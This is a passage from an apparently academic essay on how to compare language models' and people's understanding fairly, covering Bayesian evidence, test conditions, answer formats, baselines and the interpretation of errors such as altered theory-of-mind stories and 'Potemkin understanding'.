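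This requirement would also count against people. If neuroscientists one day explained everything a person did in terms of signals between neurons, it would be strange to conclude that the person had never understood anything. A system can understand even when we can explain how it works, and the explanation may even show how it understands. The engineers' knowledge is also limited. Leon Bergen, one of the four who wrote the *Nature* piece, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful". Vannacci is right, though, that a model's answers often have a realistic rival explanation, while a person's rarely do.

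The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes better use of this difference in a comment on Daily Nous. He compares judging intelligence to judging whether something in a grocery store grew on a tree. A quick look is normally enough, but it wouldn't be if we knew that many people had spent a long time making objects that looked like fruit, and that we might be looking at some of them. Similarly, he says, it is relevant that a person produced an answer with a normal human brain and no phone, and that a model never grew up or went to school. Taking account of this is not bias, because any inference to the best explanation should use all the available information.

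Maudlin's comparison shows why the same answer can be weaker evidence when it comes from a model, but not that the answer is worthless. A shopper who has heard about the fake fruit can still check a piece by cutting it open. Maudlin goes further and would never call a system intelligent from its output alone because, like Block, he thinks a large enough look-up table could do just as well. On his view, we start from our own case and attribute intelligence to others when we think they are doing something suitably similar to what we do.

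### Inferring understanding from behaviour

Palminteri and Wu (2026), in *Beyond computational equivalence*, argue that we should not insist that a model's process match a person's. Their subject is consciousness, which they think current models very likely lack, partly because models start each conversation afresh and can take on any number of personalities. But much of their reasoning applies to any mental process that we cannot observe directly.

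They criticise the principle that a machine has a mental process only if it carries out the same computations that produce the process in people. They accept that a proven match would be enough to attribute the process. But to require a match, we would need an explicit theory of the computations in people and a way to tell whether the machine carries them out. They think we have neither for consciousness in language models. Scientists also developed their theories of human computation to explain human behaviour, so a critic who demands a matching computation from a machine is asking for something nobody has directly observed in another person.

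Palminteri and Wu propose that we attribute a mental process when it helps to explain and predict what a system does. Against the look-up table example, they argue that no real machine could store an answer to everything, or find the right one fast enough to keep up a conversation. Maudlin thinks the table's size doesn't matter, because the example only has to show that good output and intelligence are different things. The example does show this, so intelligence cannot be defined as good output. But a table that nobody could build gives the examiner no practical reason to doubt an actual answer about tides. To have such a reason, the examiner needs to identify a way that a real system might be producing the answer without understanding it.

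Their proposal may work better for understanding than for consciousness. If understanding is an ability, a candidate who answers new questions about the tides is using that ability, whereas someone who describes an experience may not be having it. If understanding is instead having an internal model of the tides, the candidate's answers are less direct evidence of it but can still be strong.

### The odds form of Bayes' rule

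Palminteri and Wu express the inference with Bayes' rule, which says how a new result should change a probability. Let U mean that the candidate understands the tides and R be the result, such as a score of at least eight out of ten. We can calculate the probability that U and R are both true in two ways, starting from either one:

P(R) × P(U | R) = P(U) × P(R | U)

The vertical bar means "given that". Dividing both sides by P(R) gives Bayes' rule:

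P(U | R) = P(R | U) × P(U) / P(R)

Here P(U) is the prior, the probability that the candidate understands before we know the result. P(U | R) is the posterior, the probability once we know it. The same reasoning gives the probability that the candidate does not understand:

P(not-U | R) = P(R | not-U) × P(not-U) / P(R)

If we divide the equation for U by the equation for not-U, P(R) cancels out:

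P(U | R) / P(not-U | R) = [P(R | U) / P(R | not-U)] × [P(U) / P(not-U)]

The term on the left is the odds after the result that the candidate understands, and the last term is the odds before it. The middle term is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the candidate understands divided by its probability if the candidate doesn't. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the examiner initially gives the student and the model each a 0.5 probability of understanding. Either would have a 0.8 chance of scoring at least eight if they understood. Without understanding, the student would have only a 0.05 chance, but the model would have a 0.4 chance because it has trained on similar questions.

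| Hypothetical case | Student | Model, familiar questions | Model, fresh questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of understanding | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of the score with understanding | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Probability of the score without understanding | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Likelihood ratio | 16 | 2 | 16 |
| Posterior probability of understanding | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.94 |

For the student, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.05, or 16. The odds were even, so they become 16 to 1, which is a probability of 16/17, or about 0.94. For the model, 0.8 divided by 0.4 is 2, so the odds become 2 to 1 and the probability is about 0.67. If an examiner wanted to be at least 90% sure before giving credit, the student would pass and the model would not, even though they had the same score and the examiner used the same rule. If the examiner then wrote new questions that lowered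 the model's chance of succeeding without understanding to 0.05, and the model did as well on these, its probability of understanding would rise to 0.94, the same as the student's.

The same calculation applies to people. If a student had practised on similar questions the night before, and so had a 0.4 chance of scoring eight without understanding, the probability that the student understood would also be 0.67.

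The priors could differ as well. Palminteri and Wu put the probability that another person is conscious at effectively 1, but recommend a low prior for language models because they are physically very different from us and no machine is known to be conscious. They conclude that the same behaviour can justify different verdicts, since it takes more evidence to overcome a lower prior. The gap should be smaller for understanding the tides, because many people don't understand them and the prior for a person is therefore lower.

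More evidence can shrink even a large gap. If the examiner had started at 0.9 for the student and 0.1 for the model, a likelihood ratio of 16 would have raised those probabilities to 0.99 and 0.64. A second set of questions, if it were just as informative and independent of the first, would raise the model's probability to 0.97. Further questions would be pointless only if the prior were exactly zero.

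An examiner also has to avoid counting the same fact twice. The model's training on similar questions makes a high score less informative, so the examiner should account for it in the likelihood ratio. The training does not by itself make the model less likely to understand the tides, just as reading about the tides does not make a student less likely to understand them. An examiner who also lowered the prior because of the training would be counting it against the model twice.

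### When different verdicts are fair

An examiner can fairly ask the model for more evidence if they have good grounds for thinking that the probabilities differ and would ask the same of a person in the same position. Gilestro's historical cases show how this can go wrong. He describes a "mimicry trap", in which people who are already convinced that something cannot have a capacity reclassify as imitation the behaviour they would accept as evidence of that capacity in anyone else.

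One of Gilestro's cases is the poet Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston. According to Gilestro, printers refused to publish her poems in 1772 because they did not believe an African woman could have written them. Eighteen prominent citizens, including the governor, questioned her about the classics and signed a statement that she was the author. White poets did not routinely face such questioning. Even after this, Thomas Jefferson wrote that religion had produced a Phillis Wheatley but "could not produce a poet". Gilestro stresses that he is comparing only the form of the reasoning, and that nothing in the debate about AI is comparable to the wrongs of slavery.

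Both Wheatley's examiners and the researchers who doubted BERT asked for more than a good performance. But the researchers could point to the verbal clues behind BERT's score. According to Gilestro, the printers doubted Wheatley because they had a low opinion of Africans, not because they had evidence that anyone could write such poems without being able to write poetry. Even after Wheatley satisfied her examiners, Jefferson did not accept her as a poet.

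Gilestro finds the same pattern in research on animals. The primatologist Frans de Waal coined "anthropodenial" for refusing to credit animals with humanlike mental abilities whatever they do. New Caledonian crows bend wire into hooks and use one tool to fetch another, but for decades critics attributed each new feat to instinct, conditioning or some narrow adaptation. Gilestro also describes a 2017 experiment in which bumblebees watched another bee roll a ball to a target for sugar. The watching bees then rolled the ball nearest the target, although the demonstrator had moved one further away, so they were not just copying what they had seen.

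Some of those critics may have had good reasons at the time. An animal can do something impressive by instinct, and it takes further experiments to rule this out, just as fresh questions help to rule out memorised answers. As with chess, moving to a harder test is reasonable if someone has found an easier way to pass the old one, and suspicious otherwise.

Gilestro proposes seven tests for telling reasonable doubts from unfair ones. He thinks failing one of the first three in the table is enough to show a problem, while the others matter only when someone fails them repeatedly.

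| Test | Question for the sceptic |
|---|---|
| Falsifiability | What evidence would change your mind? |
| Invisible absence | Is the missing quality one that nobody could observe? |
| Ontological precedence | Does your conclusion follow from what the system is, whatever it does? |
| Consistency | Would you apply this standard to people? |
| Goalposts | Did your criteria change after a system met them? |
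| Mechanism | Are you objecting to how the system works, and not to what it does? |
| Contamination | Does learning disqualify a machine but not a person? |

The test of ontological precedence is too strict as it stands, because it also flags honest claims about what understanding consists of, such as Penrose's view that it requires awareness. Such a claim may be mistaken, but anyone who rejects it has to argue about the definition. Gilestro's complaint applies when someone presents such a claim as if the model's performance supported it. He accepts several forms of scepticism as legitimate, including doubts about whether a model's words connect to the world and whether benchmarks measure what they are supposed to.

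He also sets three constraints on any criterion a sceptic proposes. It must be operational, meaning that someone could in principle run the test and measure the outcome. It must be consistent, so that meeting it would also count as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal. The sceptic must also fix it in advance and agree to change the verdict if a system meets it. "Real understanding" fails the first constraint because it specifies no test. Answering eight of ten new questions about altered tides satisfies all three, provided the sceptic agrees beforehand that it would count.

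Consistency in this sense allows an examiner to give the same success different weight for different candidates. The examiner can accept a high score as evidence for both candidates while treating it as stronger evidence for the student, as in the example with likelihood ratios of 16 and 2. Someone who wants to test the model on fresh questions can therefore satisfy Gilestro's constraints, provided they have some idea what further result would be enough.

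Gilestro's most ambitious argument is about sceptics who accept everything a model does, and everything researchers might find inside it, but say it still lacks some essence of real intelligence. If this essence makes no difference to anything we could observe, every result is equally probable with or without it, so the likelihood ratio is always 1 and the odds never change. Gilestro contrasts this with electrons, which we can't see either, but which affect many things we can measure. A sceptic can escape the argument by saying what observable difference the essence would make.

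The calculation applies to people too. If no result could be evidence that the model lacks the essence, no result could be evidence that the student has it. A sceptic might still infer from their own case, as Mill did, that other people with similar bodies have it, so the argument doesn't prove that there is no such essence. But a sceptic who attributes it to the student and not the model is relying entirely on the prior, and nothing either candidate says in the examination could change that judgement.

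## Testing people and models under comparable conditions

How much a score should change the examiner's mind depends on the test conditions. Suppose the student gets a practice question and a description of a good answer, while the model gets only the ten questions about altered tides. If the model scores four, it may not understand the tides, or it may not have known how much explanation the examiner wanted. Only the student was shown what the examiner wanted, so the difference between their scores could come from that help or from a difference in understanding.

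### Competence, performance and auxiliary demands

Psychologists distinguish what someone is able to do from what they do on a particular test. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) first define competence as the internal knowledge behind an ability, and performance as the behaviour we see when a system uses that ability. They credit this definition to the psychologist Chaz Firestone. Because some people would object to saying that a model has "knowledge", they also define performance as how closely behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. For example, a competent student may perform badly because of panic, while one who cheats may perform well without being competent.

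According to Millière and Rathkopf, researchers who test people worry that a subject may pass a test without having the ability it is meant to measure, and also that a subject may fail despite having it. They say researchers who test models worry almost entirely about the first error. They think this difference in treatment needs to be justified, and that researchers rarely do so.

Many undeserved failures come from auxiliary demands, which are requirements of a test that are not part of the ability it is meant to measure. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, give the example of an arithmetic test. Using larger numbers makes the arithmetic itself harder, while turning the sums into word problems adds a demand on reading. Millière and Rathkopf suggest that a demand is auxiliary only if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent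 of the ability being tested. Reading meets the second condition in a test of arithmetic but not in a test of reading.

### Instructions and practice

In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", one subject-verb pair sits inside another. A reader has to match "holds" with "man" and "are" with "keys", ignoring the nouns in between. Many linguists consider the ability to handle such nesting a hallmark of human language.

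In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) tested four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019. They checked whether it gave a higher probability to the right form of each verb than to the wrong one. When no phrase like "near the cabinets" separated the subject and verb of the inner clause, GPT-2 made almost no mistakes on that verb. When there was such a phrase, it did worse than chance in the hardest condition, where the inner subject was singular and the other two nouns were plural ("The keys that the man near the cabinets holds").

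The human results came from an earlier paper by Lakretz's group, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), in which 61 Italian students looked for errors in Italian sentences. The students received instructions, did 40 practice trials at the start of each of two sessions, and learned after every answer whether it was right. They still did only slightly better than chance on the hardest inner verb. GPT-2 received no instructions, practice or feedback.

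*LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) reports that Andrew Lampinen later repeated the comparison, giving the models either two or eight example sentences before each test. He used two versions of the model Chinchilla, with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. With two examples, the smaller version did at least as well as people, and better on the more complex sentences. The larger version did better than people on almost every structure. Both versions improved with eight examples. Lampinen pointed out that two examples contained less information than the instructions the people had received.

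Chinchilla is also much larger than GPT-2, so this does not show that GPT-2 had a hidden ability, but it does show that the original result did not justify a general conclusion about this kind of model. Both models are now outdated, and Lappin cites an argument by Oh and Linzen (2025) that current models generally surpass people on most linguistic tasks.

The people were also at a disadvantage because each word appeared on the screen for a quarter of a second and they could not go back, whereas the models had access to all the earlier words. Oh and Linzen think this access explains much of the models' advantage. A test of whether someone knows the rules of agreement should let people reread the sentence, but a test of how well they follow speech should keep the limit on memory.

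### Answer format

In a dispute about simpler judgements of grammar, the main issue was how the candidates had to answer. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, took 80 English sentences, half of them ungrammatical, and asked three models ten times whether each was grammatically correct. The models were two versions of GPT-3, davinci2 and davinci3, and an early ChatGPT. They were correct 57% of the time, barely better than guessing, and often changed their answers to the same sentence. They answered yes 75% of the time. Davinci3 did so most often, at 89%, so it got nearly all the grammatical sentences right and most of the ungrammatical ones wrong. Eighty native speakers were much better at spotting the ungrammatical sentences, and more consistent.

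Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, replied that the question also tests knowledge of what "grammatically correct" means. They paired each sentence with one that differed only in the grammatical feature being tested, and checked which one the model assigned a higher probability. By this measure, the GPT-3 models were correct almost every time, except on sentences with clauses nested inside clauses, where people had also scored only 47%.

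Hu and colleagues also noticed that people had pressed one of two keys, while the models had answered freely. When the researchers gave the models exactly the same instructions as the people, davinci2 and davinci3 stayed near chance, but the newer GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than the people. The researchers also questioned the answer key. For example, 43% of the participants accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the key counted as wrong.

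A rejoinder defending Dentella and colleagues accused Hu and colleagues of a double standard in the models' favour, because people had judged sentences one at a time while the models were tested on pairs. It argued that if probability reflects grammaticality, some cut-off should separate the grammatical sentences from the rest. The best possible cut-off classified only 60% of the sentences correctly for davinci2 and 58% for davinci3. The rejoinder also objected that Hu and colleagues had marked answers too generously. When one model replied "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", they counted the final letter as the answer "C", for correct. Finally, the test sentences were already online when Hu and colleagues tested the newer models.

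The complaint about pairs is partly fair, because people can judge a sentence on its own. But a cut-off on raw probability is a poor test of whether a model can. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) explains that a sentence's probability also depends on how likely people are to want to say it. People usually talk about one moon, so "The moon emerge" could be more probable than the correct "The moons emerge".

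Length causes a similar problem. Suppose every word in a correct ten-word sentence has a probability of 0.1, given the words before it. The sentence has a probability of 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If a five-word sentence has four words with that same probability and one wrong word with a probability of 0.001, its probability is one in ten million, which is a thousand times higher than that of the correct sentence.

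Researchers can correct for some of this. Lappin describes a score called SLOR:

SLOR(S) = [log P(S) − log Pᵤ(S)] / |S|

Here P(S) is the probability the model gives the sentence S, Pᵤ(S) is the probability it would have if only the frequency of each word mattered, and |S| is its length. Length and rare words therefore don't lower a sentence's score. Lappin also reports a 2026 experiment by Jang and colleagues that used single sentences published after the models' training. Probabilities corrected in a similar way correlated at 0.72 to 0.79 with people's acceptability ratings. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for ratings directly, the correlation was 0.89. These models clearly did not need pairs of sentences to judge acceptability, though acceptability is not quite the same as grammaticality.

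Both sides' main findings can be true of davinci2 and davinci3. These models gave higher probabilities to grammatical sentences than to their ungrammatical counterparts, but could not reliably say whether a sentence was grammatical. The first finding matters more for judging whether they had picked up the patterns of English, though the second matters more to someone who wants a proofreader.

### Demands that hide ability in smaller models

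Developmental psychologists have long known that a test's format can hide what a child knows. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, well before they can name it themselves. Hu and Frank asked whether extra task demands also reduce the performance of weaker language models more than that of stronger ones. They tested 13 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

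In one problem Hu and Frank used, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. In the more demanding version, the model had to write the answer, while in the less demanding one, Hu and Frank checked whether it gave a higher probability to $1.50 or $3. For grammar, they similarly compared asking a model which of two sentences was correct with checking which one it gave a higher probability.

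They measured the "demand gap" as a difference in log odds:

gap = log[a / (1 − a)] − log[b / (1 − b)]

Here a is accuracy with the less demanding method and b is accuracy with the more demanding one. A small model that scored 80% and 55% would have a gap of 1.19, while a large model that scored 95% and 90% would have a gap of 0.75.

The gap generally shrank as models got larger. It stayed roughly flat in one model family, Pythia, and the trend for problems like the one about the coat was not statistically significant. Hu and Frank also followed one model through its training, and its abilities appeared earlier when they used the less demanding methods.

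Guessing may explain part of the gap between writing an answer and choosing one, because choosing the right answer by luck is much easier than writing it by luck. The grammar comparison avoids this problem because both methods offered two options. If the trend continues, the wording of a simple question should matter less for today's much larger models, though they may still lose marks because of the format of harder tasks.

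### Time, tools and attempts

People and models should have the same tools, including room to write out their reasoning. Millière and Rathkopf point out that the same model can fail a problem when allowed only a little text and solve it when allowed more. A student's minutes can't be converted into a model's words, so an examiner can't give them strictly equal time. It is more useful to give both as much as they can use, or to report how each one's score changes with the time or text allowed.

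Extra attempts can make a large difference. If a candidate has probability p of answering correctly on each independent attempt, the probability of at least one correct answer in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Someone with a 30% chance of answering correctly on each attempt will get at least one correct answer in ten attempts about 97% of the time. An examiner who lets the model try ten times and keeps its best answer should do the same for the student, or count only the first attempt for both. The examiner could also take the most common answer, but that does not remove a bias. When Dentella and colleagues did this, the proportion of yes answers rose from 75% to 85%.

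Trying many versions of the instructions and reporting the best result has the same effect as allowing extra attempts. The examiner can avoid this by using practice questions to choose the wording, then keeping it unchanged for the test.

### Which people to compare with

"Human performance" depends on which humans take the test. For this reason, Qiu, Duan and Cai (2024) used two baselines in *Grammaticality Representation in ChatGPT as Compared to Linguists and Laypeople*. GPT-4's lead over people in the grammar dispute means its answers were closer to the answer key than those of ordinary speakers, many of whom disagreed with the key. Excluding participants can also raise the baseline. Dentella and colleagues sensibly left out 14 people who failed simple attention checks, so they compared the models with people who were paying attention.

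The choice of baseline matters even more in the study of news sources that Quattrociocchi and colleagues used against the claim that models have general intelligence. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) ran two tests. In the first, six models rated 2,286 English-language news sites as reliable or unreliable from the text of their homepages. Loru and colleagues compared these ratings with those of NewsGuard, whose journalists score sites from 0 to 100 on nine criteria. *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* explains that a site needs 60 points to count as reliable.

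The models identified 85–97% of the unreliable sites, but two models also rejected about a third of the reliable ones. Even a model with the worst result on both kinds of site would have agreed with NewsGuard about 75% of the time.

No non-experts took part in that test. In the second test, 50 non-experts and a system built on Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same procedure. They chose and ranked five criteria, read a site's homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. On 27 Italian-language sites, the Gemini system correctly identified every unreliable one but did poorly on the reliable ones. The non-experts' verdicts had almost no relation to NewsGuard's.

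Loru and colleagues nevertheless describe the models' success as simulated judgement. They coined "epistemia" for the illusion of knowledge that arises when plausibility replaces verification. Their best evidence is that models could rate sites almost as well from the web address alone. One model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was 0.78 with only the address and 0.86 with the homepage. The models also tended to associate politically charged words with unreliability, and they wrongly rejected reliable right-leaning sites more often than other reliable sites. In the second test, Gemini usually ranked openness about ownership among its top three criteria, while people rarely chose it and gave more weight to tone and writing.

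Gilestro's complaint that this dismisses the models' success but excuses the people's failure relies partly on a mismatched comparison. The 85–97% figure for the models covers only unreliable sites in the English test, while the people's results come from the Italian test. The direct comparison involved one system and 27 sites. Catching every unreliable site is also less impressive if the system rejects many reliable ones. Similarly, davinci3 succeeded with grammatical sentences largely by answering yes.

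But his main objection still holds. Both the people and the Gemini system ranked factual accuracy first. Loru and colleagues write that in people this "likely reflects deliberative reasoning", while in models it comes from learned associations between words. They did not observe the reasoning of either, and they acknowledge that people often rely on surface cues.

The result with web addresses is a better reason for doubt, since it suggests that the models partly relied on what they already knew about each site. People can also use prior knowledge, such as a newspaper's reputation. This reliance is a problem only if the claim is that the model can assess unfamiliar sites. Testing that claim would require sites that neither the model nor the people had come across.

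NewsGuard's criteria also include disclosure of ownership and financing, so the Gemini system's priorities were closer to the answer key. The people might have done better if someone had told them what NewsGuard looks for. The models in both tests are now out of date, so their scores don't show how well current models would do. The students in the tides comparison should at least have studied the subject, because outscoring people who never learned about tides is weak evidence that a model understands them.

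### Whether the test measures the same thing in both

A test is valid for a group if its scores reflect the ability it is supposed to measure in that group. It can be valid for people and not for models. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses adapting methods from research on babies and animals to AI, and uses the horse Clever Hans as a warning. Hans seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with his hoof in Berlin in the early 1900s. Correct answers from a child would have been good evidence of arithmetic. But Hans was responding to small movements that his questioners made without realising it, and he failed when the questioner did not know the answer.

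The psychologist who discovered this looked for another way the horse could be succeeding and then removed it. Examiners can do the same with models. When Hu and Frank asked models which of two sentences was correct, they presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always chose the first would score 50%. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) separates grammar from probability by using grammatical sentences to which a model assigns low probability and ungrammatical ones to which it assigns high probability.

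Examiners can also check whether different tests of the same ability agree. If a model passes a multiple-choice test on the tides but can't explain any of its answers, at least one of the tests is probably measuring something else. Examiners can also try a test on a system that should fail it. If a model trained without any English passes a test of English grammar, the test has a flaw.

Similar patterns of difficulty in people and models are further evidence of competence. Hu and colleagues found that the more a GPT-3 model preferred a sentence to its partner, the more likely people were to accept that sentence, with correlations of about 0.7. This suggests that the models' probabilities and people's judgements reflected some of the same features of the sentences. A model with a different pattern could still be competent, since it may use an unfamiliar method that works.

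### How far allowances should go

Dentella and colleagues anticipated the objection that the models had not understood the question. They replied that if defenders can call any test that works for people unsuitable for models, no result could count against the claim that models have humanlike language abilities. Gilestro made the corresponding complaint about sceptics who would not accept any success.

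Millière and Rathkopf's two conditions for an auxiliary demand help to limit such excuses. A defender who blames a failure on the wording of the question should be able to explain why understanding that wording is not part of the ability being tested, and show that the model does better with different wording. If the model still fails, the excuse is wrong, and although the defender can suggest another, each wrong excuse makes it more likely that the model lacks the ability.

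Help given during a test must not supply the ability being tested. Two example sentences can show a model what kind of answer to give, but they could hardly teach it English grammar. If the test question is about tides, however, a worked solution to a nearly identical question could give away the answer. One way to check is to offer the same help to people who have never studied tides. If they fail without the help and pass with it, the help is giving away too much of the answer.

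Some allowances made in testing should also change what researchers claim. If a model distinguishes grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones only when researchers compare the probabilities it assigns them, they can claim that it makes the distinction, but not that it can tell a user which sentences are grammatical.

### Checklist for a fair comparison

Before comparing a model's score with a person's, an examiner should check the following:

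- Did both receive equally useful instructions, examples and feedback?
- Did both answer in the same form, with the same chance of guessing correctly and the same rules for marking unclear answers?
- Could both reread the question, write out their reasoning and use the same tools?
- Did both have the same number of attempts, and did the examiner settle the wording before the test?
- Who were the people, what had they studied, and whom did the examiner exclude?
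- Who wrote the answer key, and would competent people dispute it?
- Could either candidate have scored well without the ability, and did the examiner test for this?
- Which result would the model's defenders accept as a failure?

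## Interpreting errors and inconsistent answers

Even under fair conditions, people and models both make mistakes. A student or a model may explain correctly why there are two high tides a day, then say that a second Moon on the opposite side of the Earth would cancel them. The examiner has to decide whether the candidate never understood the tides or understood them and made a mistake. Examiners often give people the benefit of the doubt but deny it to models.

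### The robustness argument

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, describe a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on tests from other teachers. The tutor would start to wonder whether the student had cheated or had memorised questions that the tutor kept reusing. Critics of language models often reason in the same way:

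1. If a model has a capacity, it should succeed reliably at every type of task for which that capacity is enough.
2. The model fails at a task of this type.
3. The capacity is therefore no longer the best explanation of the model's successes, and we should be less confident that the model has it.

*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) argues that a single failure can outweigh many successes. Ullman imagines a machine that correctly answers 100 questions like 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 but fails completely on 213 × 261. It scores above 99% on average, but it has probably memorised a table instead of learning to multiply.

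Most people would get 213 × 261 wrong if they worked it out in their heads, so it matters how a candidate fails. The answer is 55,593. Someone who says 55,493 has probably made a slip in the adding and would usually get it right with pen and paper, which would not help someone who had only memorized a multiplication table.

The odds form of Bayes' rule shows how much an error should count. Suppose the odds that a candidate understands the tides are 16 to 1, and the candidate then gets another question wrong. If people who understand make this error 10% of the time and people who don't make it 50% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.2. The odds fall to 3.2 to 1, a probability of about 0.76. But if the question is so confusing that people who understand get it wrong 45% of the time, the ratio is 0.9 and the probability stays at about 0.94. These numbers are invented, but anyone who uses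 the robustness argument implicitly assumes that the error is rare among people who understand.

### Counting the letters in "strawberry"

Language models became notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". A model receives the word as tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than letter by letter, and can learn which letters they contain only from its training. Grzankowski and colleagues therefore compare the error to a limit of perception. If someone misreads a number plate from across the street, we don't conclude that they can't count. We can let them walk closer. Similarly, an examiner can put spaces between the letters of "strawberry", so that the model is more likely to receive them one at a time. If the model then counts the r's correctly, its earlier error was not due to an inability to count.

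People also make mistakes with letters they can see. In *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), four people listed the capital letters in a sentence, and three of them left out a letter or added one. The three presumably knew what a capital letter was but lost track.

Millière and Rathkopf suggest checking such excuses by asking whether the cause of the failure is among the parts and operations that produce success when things go well. Poor eyesight is a good excuse for a wrong count because it is separate from the ability to count, but skipping from three to five is not, because it is a fault in the counting itself.

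It can be hard to tell whether a model's errors show that it lacks the ability being tested or that it struggles with another part of the task. Some models could solve letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" but did worse when researchers scrambled the alphabet. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version also required counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool for running code. Millière and Rathkopf point out that people have to count too, but find it easier because they can look back at the scrambled alphabet.

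### Answering the familiar question

In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and his injured son is taken to hospital, where the surgeon says, "I can't operate, that boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Grzankowski and colleagues report that models still gave this answer when someone changed the riddle so that the mother had died, or stressed that the surgeon was a man.

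Grzankowski and colleagues compare this with the Moses illusion. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people say two, although they know that Noah built the Ark. In both cases, the question is similar enough to a familiar one to prompt the familiar answer. They concede that this particular riddle may fool people less easily.

People make similar mistakes in logic. If all architects are bakers and all bakers are chemists, then all architects are chemists. But if all architects are bakers and all chemists are bakers, nothing follows about whether any architects are chemists. Bombach, Lakshmanan and Ragni (2026), in *Response Variability and Stability in Human Reasoning*, cite a review of six studies in which 47% of people concluded from the second pair of premises that all architects are chemists, and only 31% correctly said that no conclusion followed.

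Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, found that details that shouldn't matter also affect everyday reasoning. In one question, coffee is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and people are asked whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. The correct answer is "colder", and 79% chose it. When the question said stew instead of coffee, fewer than 1% chose "colder". In the main experiment, 142 people averaged 71% correct, and many of the 46 models made similar errors. Two of the strongest models, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1, scored 87% and 90%.

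Inattention doesn't fully explain these errors. When Studdiford and Lupyan asked another 70 people some of the same questions again, those people tended to repeat their errors. The stew question may have contributed, because a reader could reasonably assume that Ali turned on the stove to heat the stew. Still, nobody would conclude from the result that people don't understand stoves.

People can therefore make an error often and predictably without lacking the capacity being tested. If a model makes the same error under the same conditions, it would be unfair to treat the error as proof that the model lacks the capacity but people do not. The shared error does not show that the model has the capacity either, so judging that still requires looking at its answers to other questions.

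### Altered stories about what people believe

Psychologists call the ability to work out what others know, want and believe "theory of mind". One standard test involves a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag, can't see inside it, and reads the label. A child has to set aside what they know about the contents to predict that Sam will expect chocolate. GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%. Michal Kosinski concluded from results like this that such models performed about as well as nine-year-old children.

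Ullman then changed the story so that the label should no longer mislead Sam.

| Change to the story | Probability GPT-3.5 gave to Sam believing "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend Sam believes has told her it contains popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

He also altered a story in which Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is away. When asked where Mark would think the cat was, GPT-3.5 gave the basket a probability of 99%, although Mark had moved the cat himself. It failed all eight of the altered stories he reported. An extra space in one story changed its answer about which food Sam was pleased to have found.

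Ullman assumed that these changes would not matter to anyone with a theory of mind. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. People and models made almost no mistakes on the standard false-belief stories. The GPT models did badly on altered versions, as Ullman had found, but the 757 people who took them also failed on half of the alterations. Strachan and colleagues could not tell whether people had stuck to the familiar story or overlooked physical details such as transparency.

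The human results mean that failing one altered story is weaker evidence against theory of mind than Ullman thought. They do not show that GPT-3.5 performs as well as people, since it failed every version Ullman reported, including the one where Sam had filled the bag herself.

In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) offer one explanation for some of the failures. They changed the story about the transparent container a little at a time, and concluded that models often failed because they did not infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. Whether this is a failure of theory of mind depends on how finely one defines the capacity, which Grzankowski and colleagues call the specificity problem. The models lacked part of the capacity if it includes working out what other people can see, but their errors had another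 source if it only means keeping track of beliefs once we know what people have seen.

The definition of theory of mind also affects how much a success counts. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) found that a model solved standard false-belief stories partly by using a general mechanism for noticing when a representation, such as a belief or a photograph, no longer matches the world. Someone who defines theory of mind as a special ability to reason about minds could say that solving these stories doesn't demonstrate it. They would then also have to ask whether people who solve them are using a special ability.

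### Potemkin understanding

The strongest argument for interpreting human and model errors differently comes from Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. In one of their examples, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then fills a gap in a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme and, when asked, recognises that the word doesn't rhyme. The researchers say no human would give this combination of answers. They named this kind of failure after Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

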